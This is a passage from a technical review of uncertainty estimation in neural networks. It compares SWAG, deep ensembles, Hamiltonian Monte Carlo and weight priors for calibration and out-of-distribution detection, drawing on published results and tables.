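Detection is different because a Gaussian in the first mode gives the unfamiliar image a confidence of 0.95, close to the familiar image's 0.97. A threshold high enough to flag the unfamiliar image would also flag every familiar image with a confidence of 0.95 or less. Averaging over the modes gives a confidence of only 0.52. However, the result with one Gaussian depends on where training ended. In the third mode, it would predict the other class with a confidence of 0.90. In the second, its confidence would be 0.50, low enough to flag the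 image. Even then, its samples would hardly disagree, with mutual information of about 0.005 compared with 0.287 for the three modes, so a detector that used mutual information could still miss the image.

The example understates how much separately trained networks disagree on familiar data. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) uses an exact relation for the Brier score, which is the squared error between the predicted probabilities and the correct label, summed over classes. The members' average Brier score minus the ensemble's equals the variance of the members' predictions, also summed over classes. In the ImageNet experiment of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, going from one network to five lowered the score from 0.317 to 0.280. The five networks' predictions therefore had an average variance of about 0.037 on familiar photographs, compared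 with 0.0001 for the familiar image in the example and 0.241 for the unfamiliar one. Separately trained networks also disagree on difficult familiar inputs, and a single Gaussian loses some accuracy and likelihood there too.

### Disagreement along one run and across runs

The calculation relies on the assumption that modes differ from each other more than samples within a mode do. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) measured these differences directly in *Deep Ensembles*. They trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with test accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%, and repeated some of the experiments on the larger tasks CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

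The researchers first compared checkpoints, the weights saved at different points of training. For each pair, they computed the cosine similarity of the weights and the share of test images that the two networks labeled differently. Checkpoints from the same run were similar on both measures. Solutions from different starts had nearly orthogonal weights, and their predictions differed by about the same amount for every pair of runs. When the researchers projected the predictions onto a plane, each run formed its own cluster.

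They then sampled new networks around a trained solution in four ways:

- moving along random directions in weight space;
- applying dropout at varying rates;
- drawing from a diagonal Gaussian fitted to recent weights, much as in SWAG-Diagonal;
- drawing from a low-rank Gaussian fitted to the main directions in which the recent weights had varied.

The samples could lie far from the trained weights, but their predictions stayed close to those of the run they came from.

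Disagreement alone is a poor measure of useful variety, because a damaged network also disagrees with the original. Fort and colleagues therefore plotted each sampled network's accuracy $a$ against its diversity,

$$\frac{d}{1-a}$$

where $d$ is the share of test images on which its label differs from the original network's. Dividing by the error rate allows for the fact that a less accurate network has more room to differ. They also worked out two idealised limits for $C$ classes and an original network with accuracy $a^*$. If the two networks make their errors independently,

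$$d_{\text{high}} = a^*(1-a) + (1-a^*)a + (1-a^*)(1-a)\,\frac{C-2}{C-1}$$

The first two terms count images that only one network gets right, and the third those that both get wrong in different ways. If the new network is instead a copy of the original with some labels changed at random,

$$d_{\text{low}} = \frac{(C-1)(a^*-a)}{C a^*-1}$$

With ten classes and an original network that is 90% accurate, a separately trained network with the same accuracy can have a diversity of up to 1.89. A randomly perturbed copy of the original has a diversity of zero at 90% accuracy and reaches 0.38 only when its accuracy falls to 85%. Retraining can therefore provide diversity without the loss of accuracy that perturbation requires.

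The experiments showed the same contrast. All four sampling methods lost accuracy as they gained diversity, and separately trained networks combined the two better on every dataset. The gap was wider for harder tasks and more powerful networks, which makes it more relevant to practice. The separately trained networks still fell short of the upper limit, so their errors remained correlated.

Most of the variety came from the random initial weights, and less from shuffling the data. Fort and colleagues also tested a Markov chain method that repeatedly raises and lowers its learning rate to move between modes. On both CIFAR datasets, its samples from successive cycles were less diverse than independent runs.

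The result most relevant to OOD detection comes from testing the CIFAR-10 networks on photographs of house numbers, which were not in their training data. For each method, the researchers drew five networks and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their predictions, which is proportional to the mutual information defined earlier.

| Source of the five networks | Divergence on house numbers |
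|---|---|
| Independent training runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Checkpoints of one run | 0.153 |
| Rank-5 Gaussian | 0.087 |
| Diagonal Gaussian | 0.034 |

Independent runs disagreed more than four times as much as samples from the low-rank Gaussian, and eleven times as much as samples from the diagonal one. Samples from both Gaussians also disagreed less than the checkpoints of one run, so part of the drop in disagreement came from the Gaussian approximation rather than from staying with one run.

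These figures probably overstate SWAG's disadvantage. For the two smaller networks, Fort and colleagues halved the learning rate every ten epochs, so the weights moved less late in training, whereas SWAG uses a constant rate. Their low-rank Gaussian also lacked the diagonal term that SWAG adds.

Fort and colleagues use "mode" to mean a distinct function, not a region of low loss. They built paths of low loss between separately trained solutions and found that accuracy stayed fairly constant along them while the predictions changed. Different functions can therefore lie within one connected region, and the experiments show that common sampling methods fail to find these functions, not that they are absent. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) makes the more cautious claim that checkpoints from one run mainly capture the local variance inside a basin.

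### What the argument assumes about disagreement

The law of total variance does not guarantee that modes will differ in their predictions on unfamiliar inputs. If all three modes in the example gave the unfamiliar image a probability of 0.95, the between-mode variance would be zero and the ensemble would be as confident as one network. Averaging over modes can improve detection only if their predictions differ more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, and if those differences add information beyond the uncertainty in each network's own predictions.

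Abe and colleagues tested this second condition. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction $p$ by $U(p) = 1 - \sum_c p_c^2$, which splits exactly:

$$U(\bar{p}) = \underbrace{\sum_c \operatorname{Var}(p_c)}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m U(p_m)}_{\text{average uncertainty of one network}}$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the ensemble's prediction. For the unfamiliar image in the example, ignoring the spread within modes, the total of 0.499 consists of 0.241 from disagreement and 0.258 from the networks' own uncertainty. The question is whether a familiar image on which single networks are equally unsure would show less disagreement.

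In their experiments it did not. They trained ensembles of five networks, ten on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, and compared disagreement on the original test images with disagreement on shifted ones. The networks disagreed more on the shifted images overall, but among images with the same average single-network uncertainty, disagreement differed between the two groups by at most a few percentage points. On these data, the networks disagreed more on shifted images because each network's predictions were more uncertain.

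This is a serious problem for the view that disagreement between modes is a special signal of unfamiliarity. A larger network can also provide much of the same benefit. An ensemble of four residual networks and a single wider network both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10, and their improvements over one small network fell largely on the same images, with a correlation of 0.81. But the shifted images, which came from new collections or had added blur, fog and other corruptions, all belonged to classes the networks had learned. A house number belongs to none of those classes, and a network can make a confident error about it that other networks do not share. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against using ensembles to remedy shifted data than against using them to detect new kinds of input.

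Some newer evidence fits the variance argument better. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that learn from synthetic tables and then predict missing labels in real ones. The training tables had up to 1,024 rows. On real tables with 1,000 rows, ensembles improved the log-probability of the correct labels by 1.7% to 3.1% over their average member. IVON, which fits one diagonal Gaussian, improved on its own mean by 0.2% to 2.5%, with the smallest gains in the largest networks. With 10,000 rows, far beyond the training range, ensembles still gained 1.8% to 2.8%, while IVON's samples gave no improvement.

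A single Gaussian therefore helped under familiar conditions but not outside them, as expected from the argument. However, the ensembles' gain was no larger on the longer tables, so this result does not show that modes disagree more as inputs become less familiar. In a separate comparison, Hülskamp and colleagues found more disagreement on datasets that their synthetic training data could not have produced. The gains they report are in prediction quality, not detection, and a Gaussian with correlated weights might have kept more of them.

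## The case that even exact posterior averaging need not detect unfamiliar inputs

Adding modes brings an approximation closer to the exact Bayesian average, but the exact average might not detect unfamiliar inputs either. The training data rule out only weights that fit them badly, so how much the remaining networks disagree away from the data depends on the prior. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) gives the example of a model that contains just two functions, whose outputs differ for every input. Once the data identify the right function, the epistemic uncertainty disappears everywhere, even for inputs unlike the training data.

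A neural network can represent many functions, so several may fit the data but differ on other inputs. Whether they do depends on the prior over functions, which is the distribution of functions that results from drawing weights from their prior. This distribution depends on the architecture as well as the prior over weights, because the architecture determines which function each weight setting represents.

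### Exact inference in infinitely wide networks

D'Angelo and Henning avoided approximate sampling by studying networks with infinitely wide hidden layers. The output of such a network is a sum of many small contributions from its hidden units, so if the prior variance of the weights is inversely proportional to the width, the outputs for any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian under the prior. A distribution over functions with this property is a Gaussian process. Its kernel, $k(x, x')$, is the prior covariance between the outputs for $x$ and $x'$.

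For regression with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior has an exact formula. The variance of the function at a new input $x_*$ is

$$\operatorname{Var} f(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_*$$

where $K$ contains the kernel values between training inputs, and $k_*$ those between $x_*$ and the training inputs. The first term is the prior variance, and the second is the reduction due to the data. The labels do not appear, so the uncertainty depends only on the kernel, the noise and the positions of the training inputs.

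The radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $k(x,x') = e^{-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2\ell^2}$, works well for detecting unfamiliar inputs in low dimensions. Its prior variance is the same everywhere, and a training input reduces the variance only within a distance of roughly $\ell$, the length scale. The posterior variance is therefore roughly a constant minus an estimate of how densely the training data cover each region.

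The kernel of a ReLU network behaves differently. With one hidden layer, no bias terms and weights of unit variance (scaled by the width), it is $k(x,x') = xx'/2$ for two positive numbers. Suppose there is a single training input at $x = 1$, with $\sigma^2 = 0.02$ and $\ell = 1$:

| New input | Posterior variance, RBF kernel | Posterior variance, ReLU kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.564 | 0.0002 |
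| 1 | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| 3 | 0.982 | 0.173 |

With the ReLU kernel, one observation removes 96% of the prior variance at every positive input, however far away. The prior variance grows with the square of the input, so the posterior variance at 0.1 is one hundredth of that at the training input. A detector based on this variance would rate 0.1 as more familiar than the only training input.

Bias terms change these numbers, but the prior variance still grows with distance from the origin. D'Angelo and Henning found similar problems in two dimensions, using networks with biases. When the training data formed two concentric rings, ReLU networks did not have high uncertainty in the empty centre or in the gap between the rings, while the RBF kernel did. They also sampled the posteriors of small finite networks and found uncertainty patterns like those of the infinite ones.

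A network's uncertainty away from the data depends on its architecture and the scale of its weight prior. Networks with cosine activations, whose kernel is close to the RBF kernel, had high uncertainty there. On a one-dimensional regression, the same network fitted the data well whether or not the prior variance shrank with the width, but its uncertainty away from the data differed greatly between the two cases. Researchers can also design a weight prior to imitate a chosen Gaussian process, but they must first specify the region of inputs where the two should match, and nobody knows in advance where unfamiliar inputs will lie.

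The evidence from images counts much less against exact averaging. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe acknowledged in their 2021 workshop paper, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, that they had tested only low-dimensional problems. D'Angelo and Henning later applied exact Gaussian process regression to pairs of handwritten digits, with 1,000 training images per pair, and measured how well its uncertainty detected other digits and pictures of clothing.

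| Kernel | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF, length scale 1 | 99.4% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| RBF, length scale 5 | 99.5% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| RBF, length scale 10 | 99.4% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU network | 98.9% | 0.884 | 0.995 |

The ReLU kernel was about as good as the best RBF kernel on other digits and slightly better on clothing. Distance between pixel values is a poor measure of similarity between images, so an RBF kernel with a short length scale flags some ordinary test digits as unfamiliar, and one with a long length scale misses some unfamiliar images. Therefore, although the two-dimensional examples show that exact inference doesn't guarantee detection, they don't predict how well a given network will detect unfamiliar images.

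### Generalising well and flagging the unfamiliar

D'Angelo and Henning also argue that a prior chosen for good predictions can make detection worse. They fitted noisy samples of a sine wave with an RBF kernel and with a kernel that allows only periodic functions. The periodic kernel cut the average test error from 0.029 to 0.014, although both figures varied a lot between runs. But its uncertainty stayed low even far outside the training range, because a few periods of data determine a periodic function everywhere. More generally, prior knowledge improves predictions by excluding functions, which leaves fewer functions whose predictions could differ on unfamiliar inputs.

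How much this conflict matters depends on the purpose of detection. If the true function is periodic, the confident predictions outside the training range are correct, and someone who only wants to catch unreliable predictions has no reason to flag them. The conflict matters to someone who wants to catch every input unlike the training data, or whose prior knowledge may be wrong outside the range where they checked it.

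### A reference posterior for real networks

Infinite networks permit exact calculations, but the networks used in practice to classify images are finite. Izmailov and colleagues came closest to an exact average for such a network, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method treats the weights as the position of a particle on a surface whose height is the negative log posterior. It gives the particle a random push, simulates its motion in small steps, and proposes the end point as the next sample. An accept-or-reject test then corrects for the error from the finite steps.

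Each step requires the gradient over the whole training set. The researchers set the length of each simulated path to $\pi\alpha/2$, where $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of the prior, because this would give independent samples if the posterior were a Gaussian with the same standard deviation. On CIFAR-10 the prior variance was 1/5, so the path length was 0.702. With a step size of 0.00001, each sample took 70,248 passes through the data. They ran three chains from different starting points, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. This took over 60 million passes in total, compared with 500 to train an ordinary network.

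To keep the posterior well defined, they trained without random changes to the images and replaced batch normalisation, because it makes the prediction for one example depend on the others in its batch. They compared Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with other methods on ordinary test images and on images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur. The last column below gives the share of corrupted images for which each method's label matched the reference.

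| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Same label as reference, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 70.9% | 86.0% (one chain against the other two) |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| Mean-field variational Gaussian | 86.5% | 75.4% | 75.5% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Langevin dynamics | 89.3% | 78.8% | 78.0% |
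| Langevin dynamics with momentum and a cyclical learning rate | 89.6% | 76.4% | 80.9% |

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo tied with cyclical Langevin dynamics for the highest accuracy on ordinary images, but on corrupted images it was no better than a single network. Of all the approximations, cyclical Langevin dynamics matched Hamiltonian Monte Carlo most closely, yet it was less accurate on corrupted images than plain Langevin dynamics. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that good results on corrupted data may even indicate a poor approximation to the posterior.

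Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did better at detection. The confidence of its averaged prediction gave an AUROC of 0.857 for CIFAR-100 images and 0.881 for house numbers, compared with 0.853 for both from the ensemble. More accurate averaging therefore helped somewhat with house numbers and hardly at all with CIFAR-100 images, which are more like the training images. A specialised detector that measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes reached 0.882 and 0.991, so for house numbers, changing what the detector measured helped far more than improving the average.

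### How well the chains explored the posterior

These results apply to the exact posterior only if the chains sampled it properly. Izmailov and colleagues checked this with a statistic called $\hat{R}$, which compares the variance of the pooled chains with the average variance within one chain. A value near 1 means that one chain covers about as much as all of them. On CIFAR-10, $\hat{R}$ was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities for test images. It was very large for some individual weights, so the chains were sampling different regions of weight space. This need not affect predictions, since different weights can represent the same function.

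The researchers acknowledge that no check can rule out that every chain missed a large region of the posterior, and Sommer and Rügamer's more recent assessment is similar. A more specific reason for doubt is that the $\hat{R}$ values for predictions come from ordinary test images. On corrupted images, one chain chose the same label as the other two combined only 86% of the time, down from 94% on ordinary images, and the total variation distance between their predictions rose from 0.074 to 0.133. Some increase is natural because corrupted images are harder to classify, but the chains agree least on the kind of input for which an exact answer would be most useful.

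Incomplete exploration is unlikely to be the main reason for the poor accuracy on corrupted images, because the same failure appears in much smaller networks and a proven result about the exact posterior explains part of it.

### Weights that the training data leave undetermined

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* traces the failure to weights that have no effect on the training predictions. Covariate shift means that the inputs change while the correct label for any given input stays the same. In a fully connected network, hidden unit $j$ receives $\sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$, where $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$ and $b_j$ is a bias. If pixel $i$ is black in every training image, $x_i$ is zero and so is the product $x_i w_{ij}$. As in the earlier black-pixel example, the posterior of $w_{ij}$ is then identical to its prior, provided the prior treats $w_{ij}$ as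 independent of the other weights. Ordinary training instead shrinks $w_{ij}$ towards zero. When pixel $i$ is bright in a test image, it therefore has little effect on the ordinary network, but in each network sampled from the posterior it adds a different random number to the hidden unit's input.

The added noise can be substantial. If 100 such pixels change from 0 to 1 and the prior variance is 0.01, the noise in each hidden unit has a variance of 100 × 0.01 = 1. Averaging over samples does not remove its effect, because the network is nonlinear. A ReLU unit turns noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 into a signal with a mean of 0.40. In a model that is linear in its weights, the noise would cancel out of the average prediction.

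Pixels that are always black are only the simplest case. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are always equally bright. Their contribution to a hidden unit is

$$x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2)(w_1 + w_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_2)(w_1 - w_2)$$

In training, $x_1 - x_2$ is always zero, so the data determine only the sum of the weights. With independent Gaussian priors of equal variance, the difference $w_1 - w_2$ keeps its full prior spread and affects predictions when noise makes the pixels unequal. The paper proves the same result for any linear combination of inputs that is constant across the training data. In convolutional networks, which apply the same weights to every small patch of an image, the combination must be constant across all patches.

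The experiments fit this explanation. In networks trained on handwritten digits, weights along directions where the training images hardly varied had almost exactly the same spread in posterior samples as in the prior, whereas ordinary training set them close to zero. Noise along the 50 directions of lowest variance hurt the Bayesian average but not the ordinary network, while the two were similarly robust to noise along the 50 directions of highest variance. With noise added to whole images, the accuracy of a fully connected network fell from 98.2% to 43.2% under Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and from 98.5% to 70.6% with ordinary training. The Bayesian average was also worse with only 50 training images, which leave many more directions undetermined.

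Cruder approximations avoid much of the problem. Each member of a deep ensemble has weights near zero in the undetermined directions, and SWAG probably has very little variance there. But a variational Gaussian with a full covariance matrix would fail like the exact posterior. A mean-field Gaussian cannot represent most of these directions separately, so it is less affected, except when individual pixels are always black in the training data.

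### A prior that follows the data

The remedy proposed in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* is to make the prior narrow where the training inputs do not vary. The EmpCov prior (for "empirical covariance") gives the weights entering each first-layer unit the distribution

$$p(w) = \mathcal{N}(0,\ aS + \epsilon I)$$

where $S$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $a$ sets the scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. In a direction where the inputs have variance $s^2$, the weights have prior variance $as^2 + \epsilon$. If the inputs are constant there, only $\epsilon$ remains, so the posterior samples have almost no random weight to add. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels. For convolutional layers, $S$ is the covariance of image patches.

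The EmpCov prior made the Bayesian average competitive with deep ensembles for fully connected networks on digits and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The gains were largest for noise and for images from a different collection. The average still did worse than an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, and convolutional networks on digits needed a further change of prior. EmpCov also didn't help when a misleading feature predicted the label in training but was missing at test time. Priors with heavier tails than a Gaussian did not close the gap with ordinary training.

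The random weights that damage predictions could also help detection. If bright pixels in unexpected places make the sampled networks disagree, the average becomes less confident and a threshold can flag the image. A prior that removes this disagreement makes a noisy but recognisable image easier to classify, but should also make it harder to flag. SWAG's small variance in undetermined directions should have the same two effects. This is an inference from the mechanism, since the EmpCov experiments measured prediction quality, not AUROC.

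### Replies from the several-modes view

Supporters of averaging over several modes can still expect exact inference to help, even if it does not guarantee that unfamiliar inputs will be detected. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo detected house numbers better than an ensemble of 50 networks, though its prior was not designed for that purpose. Supporters can also attribute the failures under covariate shift to the prior, and argue for a better prior rather than less averaging.

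*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, whose authors include Wilson and Izmailov, notes that several approximations that are more Bayesian than ordinary training also predict better on shifted data. One is MultiSWAG, which places a SWAG Gaussian around each of several solutions. The paper adds that deep ensembles improve on single networks both in detecting unfamiliar inputs and in accuracy under shift, so the two goals need not conflict. It also rejects the defence that high uncertainty on corrupted images is appropriate caution, because a model with good uncertainty estimates should not be very uncertain about an image that is slightly noisy but recognisable.

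However, the paper's own explanation weakens the first point. Ensembles are robust because their members set undetermined weights close to zero, which the exact posterior does not do, so their success on shifted data is not evidence that they approximate the posterior well. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* interprets ensembles as Bayesian inference with a learned prior. If that is right, ensembles may do better on corrupted images partly because their prior differs from the one in the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo experiments.

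The choice of prior had little effect on familiar data. On film reviews, Izmailov and colleagues obtained accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9% with three families of prior. They conclude that the architecture matters more than the details of the weight prior. But priors that perform equally well on familiar data can produce very different uncertainty elsewhere, as in D'Angelo and Henning's regression example. Accuracy on familiar data is therefore a poor guide to choosing a prior for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

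### Recent work on priors and on the purpose of detection

A prior tailored to a specific task can reduce overconfidence. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) describes one for Bayesian neural networks that estimate the unknown parameters of scientific simulators. The design starts from a prior over functions and translates it into a prior over weights. The resulting networks were less overconfident than similar methods that didn't use Bayesian networks, and the approach can work with few simulations. This supports choosing priors by the functions they produce, but overconfidence about a simulator's parameters is a different problem from failing to detect unfamiliar images.

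A more radical criticism is that detectors should not rely on a classifier's uncertainty at all. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that uncertainty about an input's label does not measure how unfamiliar the input is. A digit that could be a 1 or a 7 is uncertain but familiar, while a picture of an unknown object may resemble one known class so strongly that every plausible network gives it the same label. A threshold on uncertainty would flag the digit and miss the unknown object. They conclude that representing epistemic uncertainty does not fix this mismatch, and neither do larger models or more data. Wilson, a leading advocate of Bayesian averaging, is a co-author.

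Li and colleagues make the same criticism of detectors based on distances between features, which can mistake an unusual but familiar input for an unfamiliar one. They also find fundamental limitations in models of the input distribution. Their argument concerns errors that remain however good the average is, so it doesn't rule out gains from better averaging on particular datasets. It does make AUROC a poor test of posterior accuracy, as D'Angelo and Henning had already argued on different grounds. Unless one knows how well the exact posterior detects a given kind of input, an approximation's AUROC cannot show how close it is to that posterior.

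## How well one Gaussian is calibrated on familiar data

The three views of the single Gaussian differ least about familiar data. If separately trained networks mostly agree there, a Gaussian around one of them should give probabilities almost as good as those from the full average. Tests on standard image datasets mostly support this, although a correction with one adjustable parameter does about as well on some measures. SWAG has been less reliable, and sometimes far too confident, with small training sets or in large models fine-tuned through a few extra weights.

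### SWAG and temperature scaling on images

Maddox and colleagues trained three architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three runs of each. They also applied SWAG to two downloaded ImageNet networks. The strongest competitor in their comparison was temperature scaling, which divides a trained network's logits $z_c$ by one number $T$ before converting them into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

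With logits of 4, 2 and 0, an ordinary network gives its top class a probability of 0.87. Dividing the logits by $T = 2$ lowers this to 0.67. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does too. $T$ is usually chosen to minimise the NLL on labelled examples kept out of training. The training examples are unsuitable because the network already fits them almost perfectly, so the best $T$ for them would leave it overconfident on new ones.

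The table gives the ECE for each network.

| Dataset and network | SGD | SWA | SWA with temperature scaling | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.0483 | 0.0408 | 0.0366 | 0.0158 |
| CIFAR-10, 164-layer residual network | 0.0255 | 0.0203 | 0.0172 | 0.0053 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.0166 | 0.0087 | 0.0080 | 0.0088 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 0.1870 | 0.1514 | 0.0291 | 0.0395 |
| CIFAR-100, 164-layer residual network | 0.1012 | 0.0700 | 0.0175 | 0.0587 |
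| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 0.0479 | 0.0684 | 0.0220 | 0.0113 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-161 | 0.0545 | 0.0509 | 0.0190 | 0.0204 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 0.0478 | 0.0605 | 0.0183 | 0.0279 |

SWAG was better calibrated than ordinary SGD in all eight cases, often by a wide margin. But temperature scaling had a lower ECE than SWAG in five of the eight, including both ImageNet networks.

SWAG had a lower NLL than temperature scaling in seven cases, though the margins were small on ImageNet (0.8303 against 0.8359 for DenseNet-161, and 0.8205 against 0.8226 for ResNet-152). Accuracy was nearly the same, so it explains little of the difference. A more likely reason is that temperature scaling applies the same $T$ to every input, whereas SWAG lowers confidence most where its sampled networks disagree. That can reduce confident mistakes, which NLL penalises heavily, even when average confidence is slightly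 off.

For the 164-layer network on CIFAR-100, SWAG had an ECE of 0.0587, oddly worse than the 0.0239 of SWAG-Diagonal, which ignores correlations between weights. SWAG-Diagonal also had the lower ECE for the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. The full Gaussian may have been too wide in these two cases and made the average underconfident, but ECE does not distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence.

Maddox and colleagues suggest choosing SWAG's learning rate by the likelihood on held-out data, so their claim that SWAG has the advantage of needing no validation data is only partly true. Its advantage is clearer when the test images come from a different collection, such as STL-10 for a network trained on CIFAR-10, because a temperature chosen on the original data may no longer fit.

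### The shifted mean and the sampling

SWAG can improve on an ordinary network by moving its weights to the SWA mean and by sampling around that mean. Only the sampling uses the Gaussian, and its effect is the difference between SWA and SWAG. The difference between SGD and SWA is the effect of moving the weights.

For the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, NLL fell from 0.796 with SGD to 0.668 with SWA and 0.608 with SWAG, so moving the mean accounted for about two thirds of the total improvement. It accounted for more than half in seven of the eight cases. In the eighth, ResNet-152 on ImageNet, 93% of the improvement came from sampling.

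The two steps improve different things, however. Moving the mean raised accuracy in every case, by up to 1.7 percentage points, and more correct answers lower the NLL. Its effect on calibration was mixed, and in two cases it made ECE worse. Sampling changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point, but it lowered ECE in seven cases and left it practically unchanged in the eighth. In six of the eight cases, most of the improvement in calibration came from sampling. Comparing SWAG with ordinary SGD on NLL alone overstates the Gaussian's contribution, because some of the improvement comes from moving the mean.

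Maddox and colleagues also averaged the predictions of the recorded iterates directly, without fitting a Gaussian. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, this gave an NLL of 0.898, better than SWAG's 0.948, so the Gaussian approximation lost some useful information. For the larger Wide ResNet, averaging the iterates gave 0.766, much worse than the 0.608 SWAG achieved by sampling from the Gaussian fitted to them.

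Sampling can improve calibration only a little when the network is already well calibrated. On CIFAR-10, the Wide ResNet with averaged weights had an ECE of 0.0087, and SWAG's was 0.0088. Willow, Park and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Bayesian E(3)-Equivariant Interatomic Potential with Iterative Restratification of Many-body Message Passing*. Their networks predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them, along with a variance for each prediction. The team trained them on 48,000 configurations of liquid boron nitride and tested them on other liquid configurations. The calibration error for energy was 0.01 for a single network and 0.02 with SWAG, and both were mildly overconfident. SWAG's typical energy error was also about 15% larger. Willow and colleagues describe SWAG's energy calibration as exceptional, but it comes mostly from training the network to predict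 its own errors.

### One Gaussian against a small ensemble

Maddox and colleagues compared SWAG with deep ensembles using the 164-layer network on CIFAR-100. The last column below converts NLL into the geometric mean, over the test images, of the probability each model assigned to the correct label.

| Method | Training runs | NLL | Typical probability of the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SGD network | 1 | 0.9465 | 0.388 |
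| Three SGD networks | 3 | 0.6922 | 0.500 |
| One SWAG Gaussian | 1 | 0.6595 | 0.517 |
| Five SGD networks | 5 | 0.6478 | 0.523 |

One SWAG training run was nearly as good as five ordinary runs. The three-network ensemble was more accurate than SWAG (82.1% against 79.9%) but had a worse NLL, so its probabilities must have been worse.

The comparison favours SWAG because the ensemble members were ordinary SGD networks, while SWAG started from averaged weights, which had an NLL of 0.7370 before any sampling. Much of SWAG's success therefore came from centring the Gaussian on better weights, and ensemble members could use averaged weights too. The comparison also didn't include an ensemble with temperature scaling. SWAG's 30 samples require six times as many passes per prediction as an ensemble of five, so the ensemble may use less compute overall when a model is trained once and then used on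 millions of inputs.

### Small training sets

CIFAR and ImageNet each provide at least 50,000 training images, but *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied training sets of 30 to 500 examples. It used five regression datasets, one of them synthetic, and small networks with two hidden layers. For each dataset and size, the researchers drew 50 random training sets, trained six methods on each, and scored the methods on a fixed test set.

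Their main score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If $F(u)$ is the predicted probability that the outcome is at most $u$, and $y$ is the actual outcome, then

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \bigl(F(u) - \mathbf{1}[u \ge y]\bigr)^2\, du$$

where $\mathbf{1}[u \ge y]$ is 1 if $u \ge y$ and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. For a prediction with no spread, CRPS is just the absolute error. Like NLL it is a proper scoring rule, but it varied much less between training sets.

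Even so, the rankings were unstable. Zhan and colleagues estimated the probability that Monte Carlo dropout has a better expected CRPS than a deep ensemble. On the synthetic data, this probability rose from 0.01 with 30 training examples to 1.00 with 50. On a dataset about the energy efficiency of buildings, it fell from 1.00 with 50 examples to 0.02 with 200. On a dataset about concrete strength, it was still 0.45 with 200 examples. A ranking from one small dataset is therefore weak evidence about the ranking on another, or even on the same dataset at a different size.

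SWAG had a more basic problem in that some runs failed. Zhan and colleagues counted a run as failed if its loss stopped being a valid number or it yielded fewer than two weight vectors for the Gaussian. The table shows the results on the synthetic data, where coverage is the share of test outcomes inside intervals meant to contain 90% of them.

| Training examples | SWAG runs that converged | CRPS, SWAG | CRPS, ensemble | Coverage, SWAG | Coverage, ensemble |
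|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 58% | 1.399 | 0.223 | 91.5% | 59.5% |
| 100 | 98% | 0.424 | 0.194 | 92.2% | 58.3% |
| 200 | 100% | 0.190 | 0.186 | 79.6% | 59.9% |
| 500 | 100% | 0.175 | 0.170 | 55.6% | 56.2% |

SWAG's scores leave out the failed runs, so they overstate its performance at the smallest dataset sizes. Its excellent coverage with 30 examples came from very wide intervals, which averaged 7.98 in width compared with 0.64 for the ensemble. Zhan and colleagues explain that with so few examples the gradient is weak and noisy, so SGD wanders instead of settling near a minimum. The Gaussian's spread then reflects this wandering as well as posterior uncertainty.

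With 500 examples, SWAG almost matched the ensemble, with an average CRPS only 0.005 worse. The standard deviation between training sets was 0.010 for SWAG and 0.005 for the ensemble. If these variations were independent and roughly Gaussian, SWAG would score better in about a third of single comparisons. On the concrete data the two were also nearly level, at 0.413 for SWAG and 0.416 for the ensemble.

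But the ensemble was a weak baseline in these tests. On the synthetic data with 500 examples, where SWAG and the ensemble performed about equally well, both were overconfident. Their 90% intervals contained only about 56% of outcomes, while dropout's contained 84%, and dropout had a better CRPS of 0.149. The individual networks also predicted the noise in the data, and Zhan and colleagues found that this predicted noise collapsed towards zero in ordinary training, which probably harmed the ensemble too. SWAG's learning rate fell during training instead of staying constant, so its late iterates would have moved less and its Gaussian may have been too narrow.

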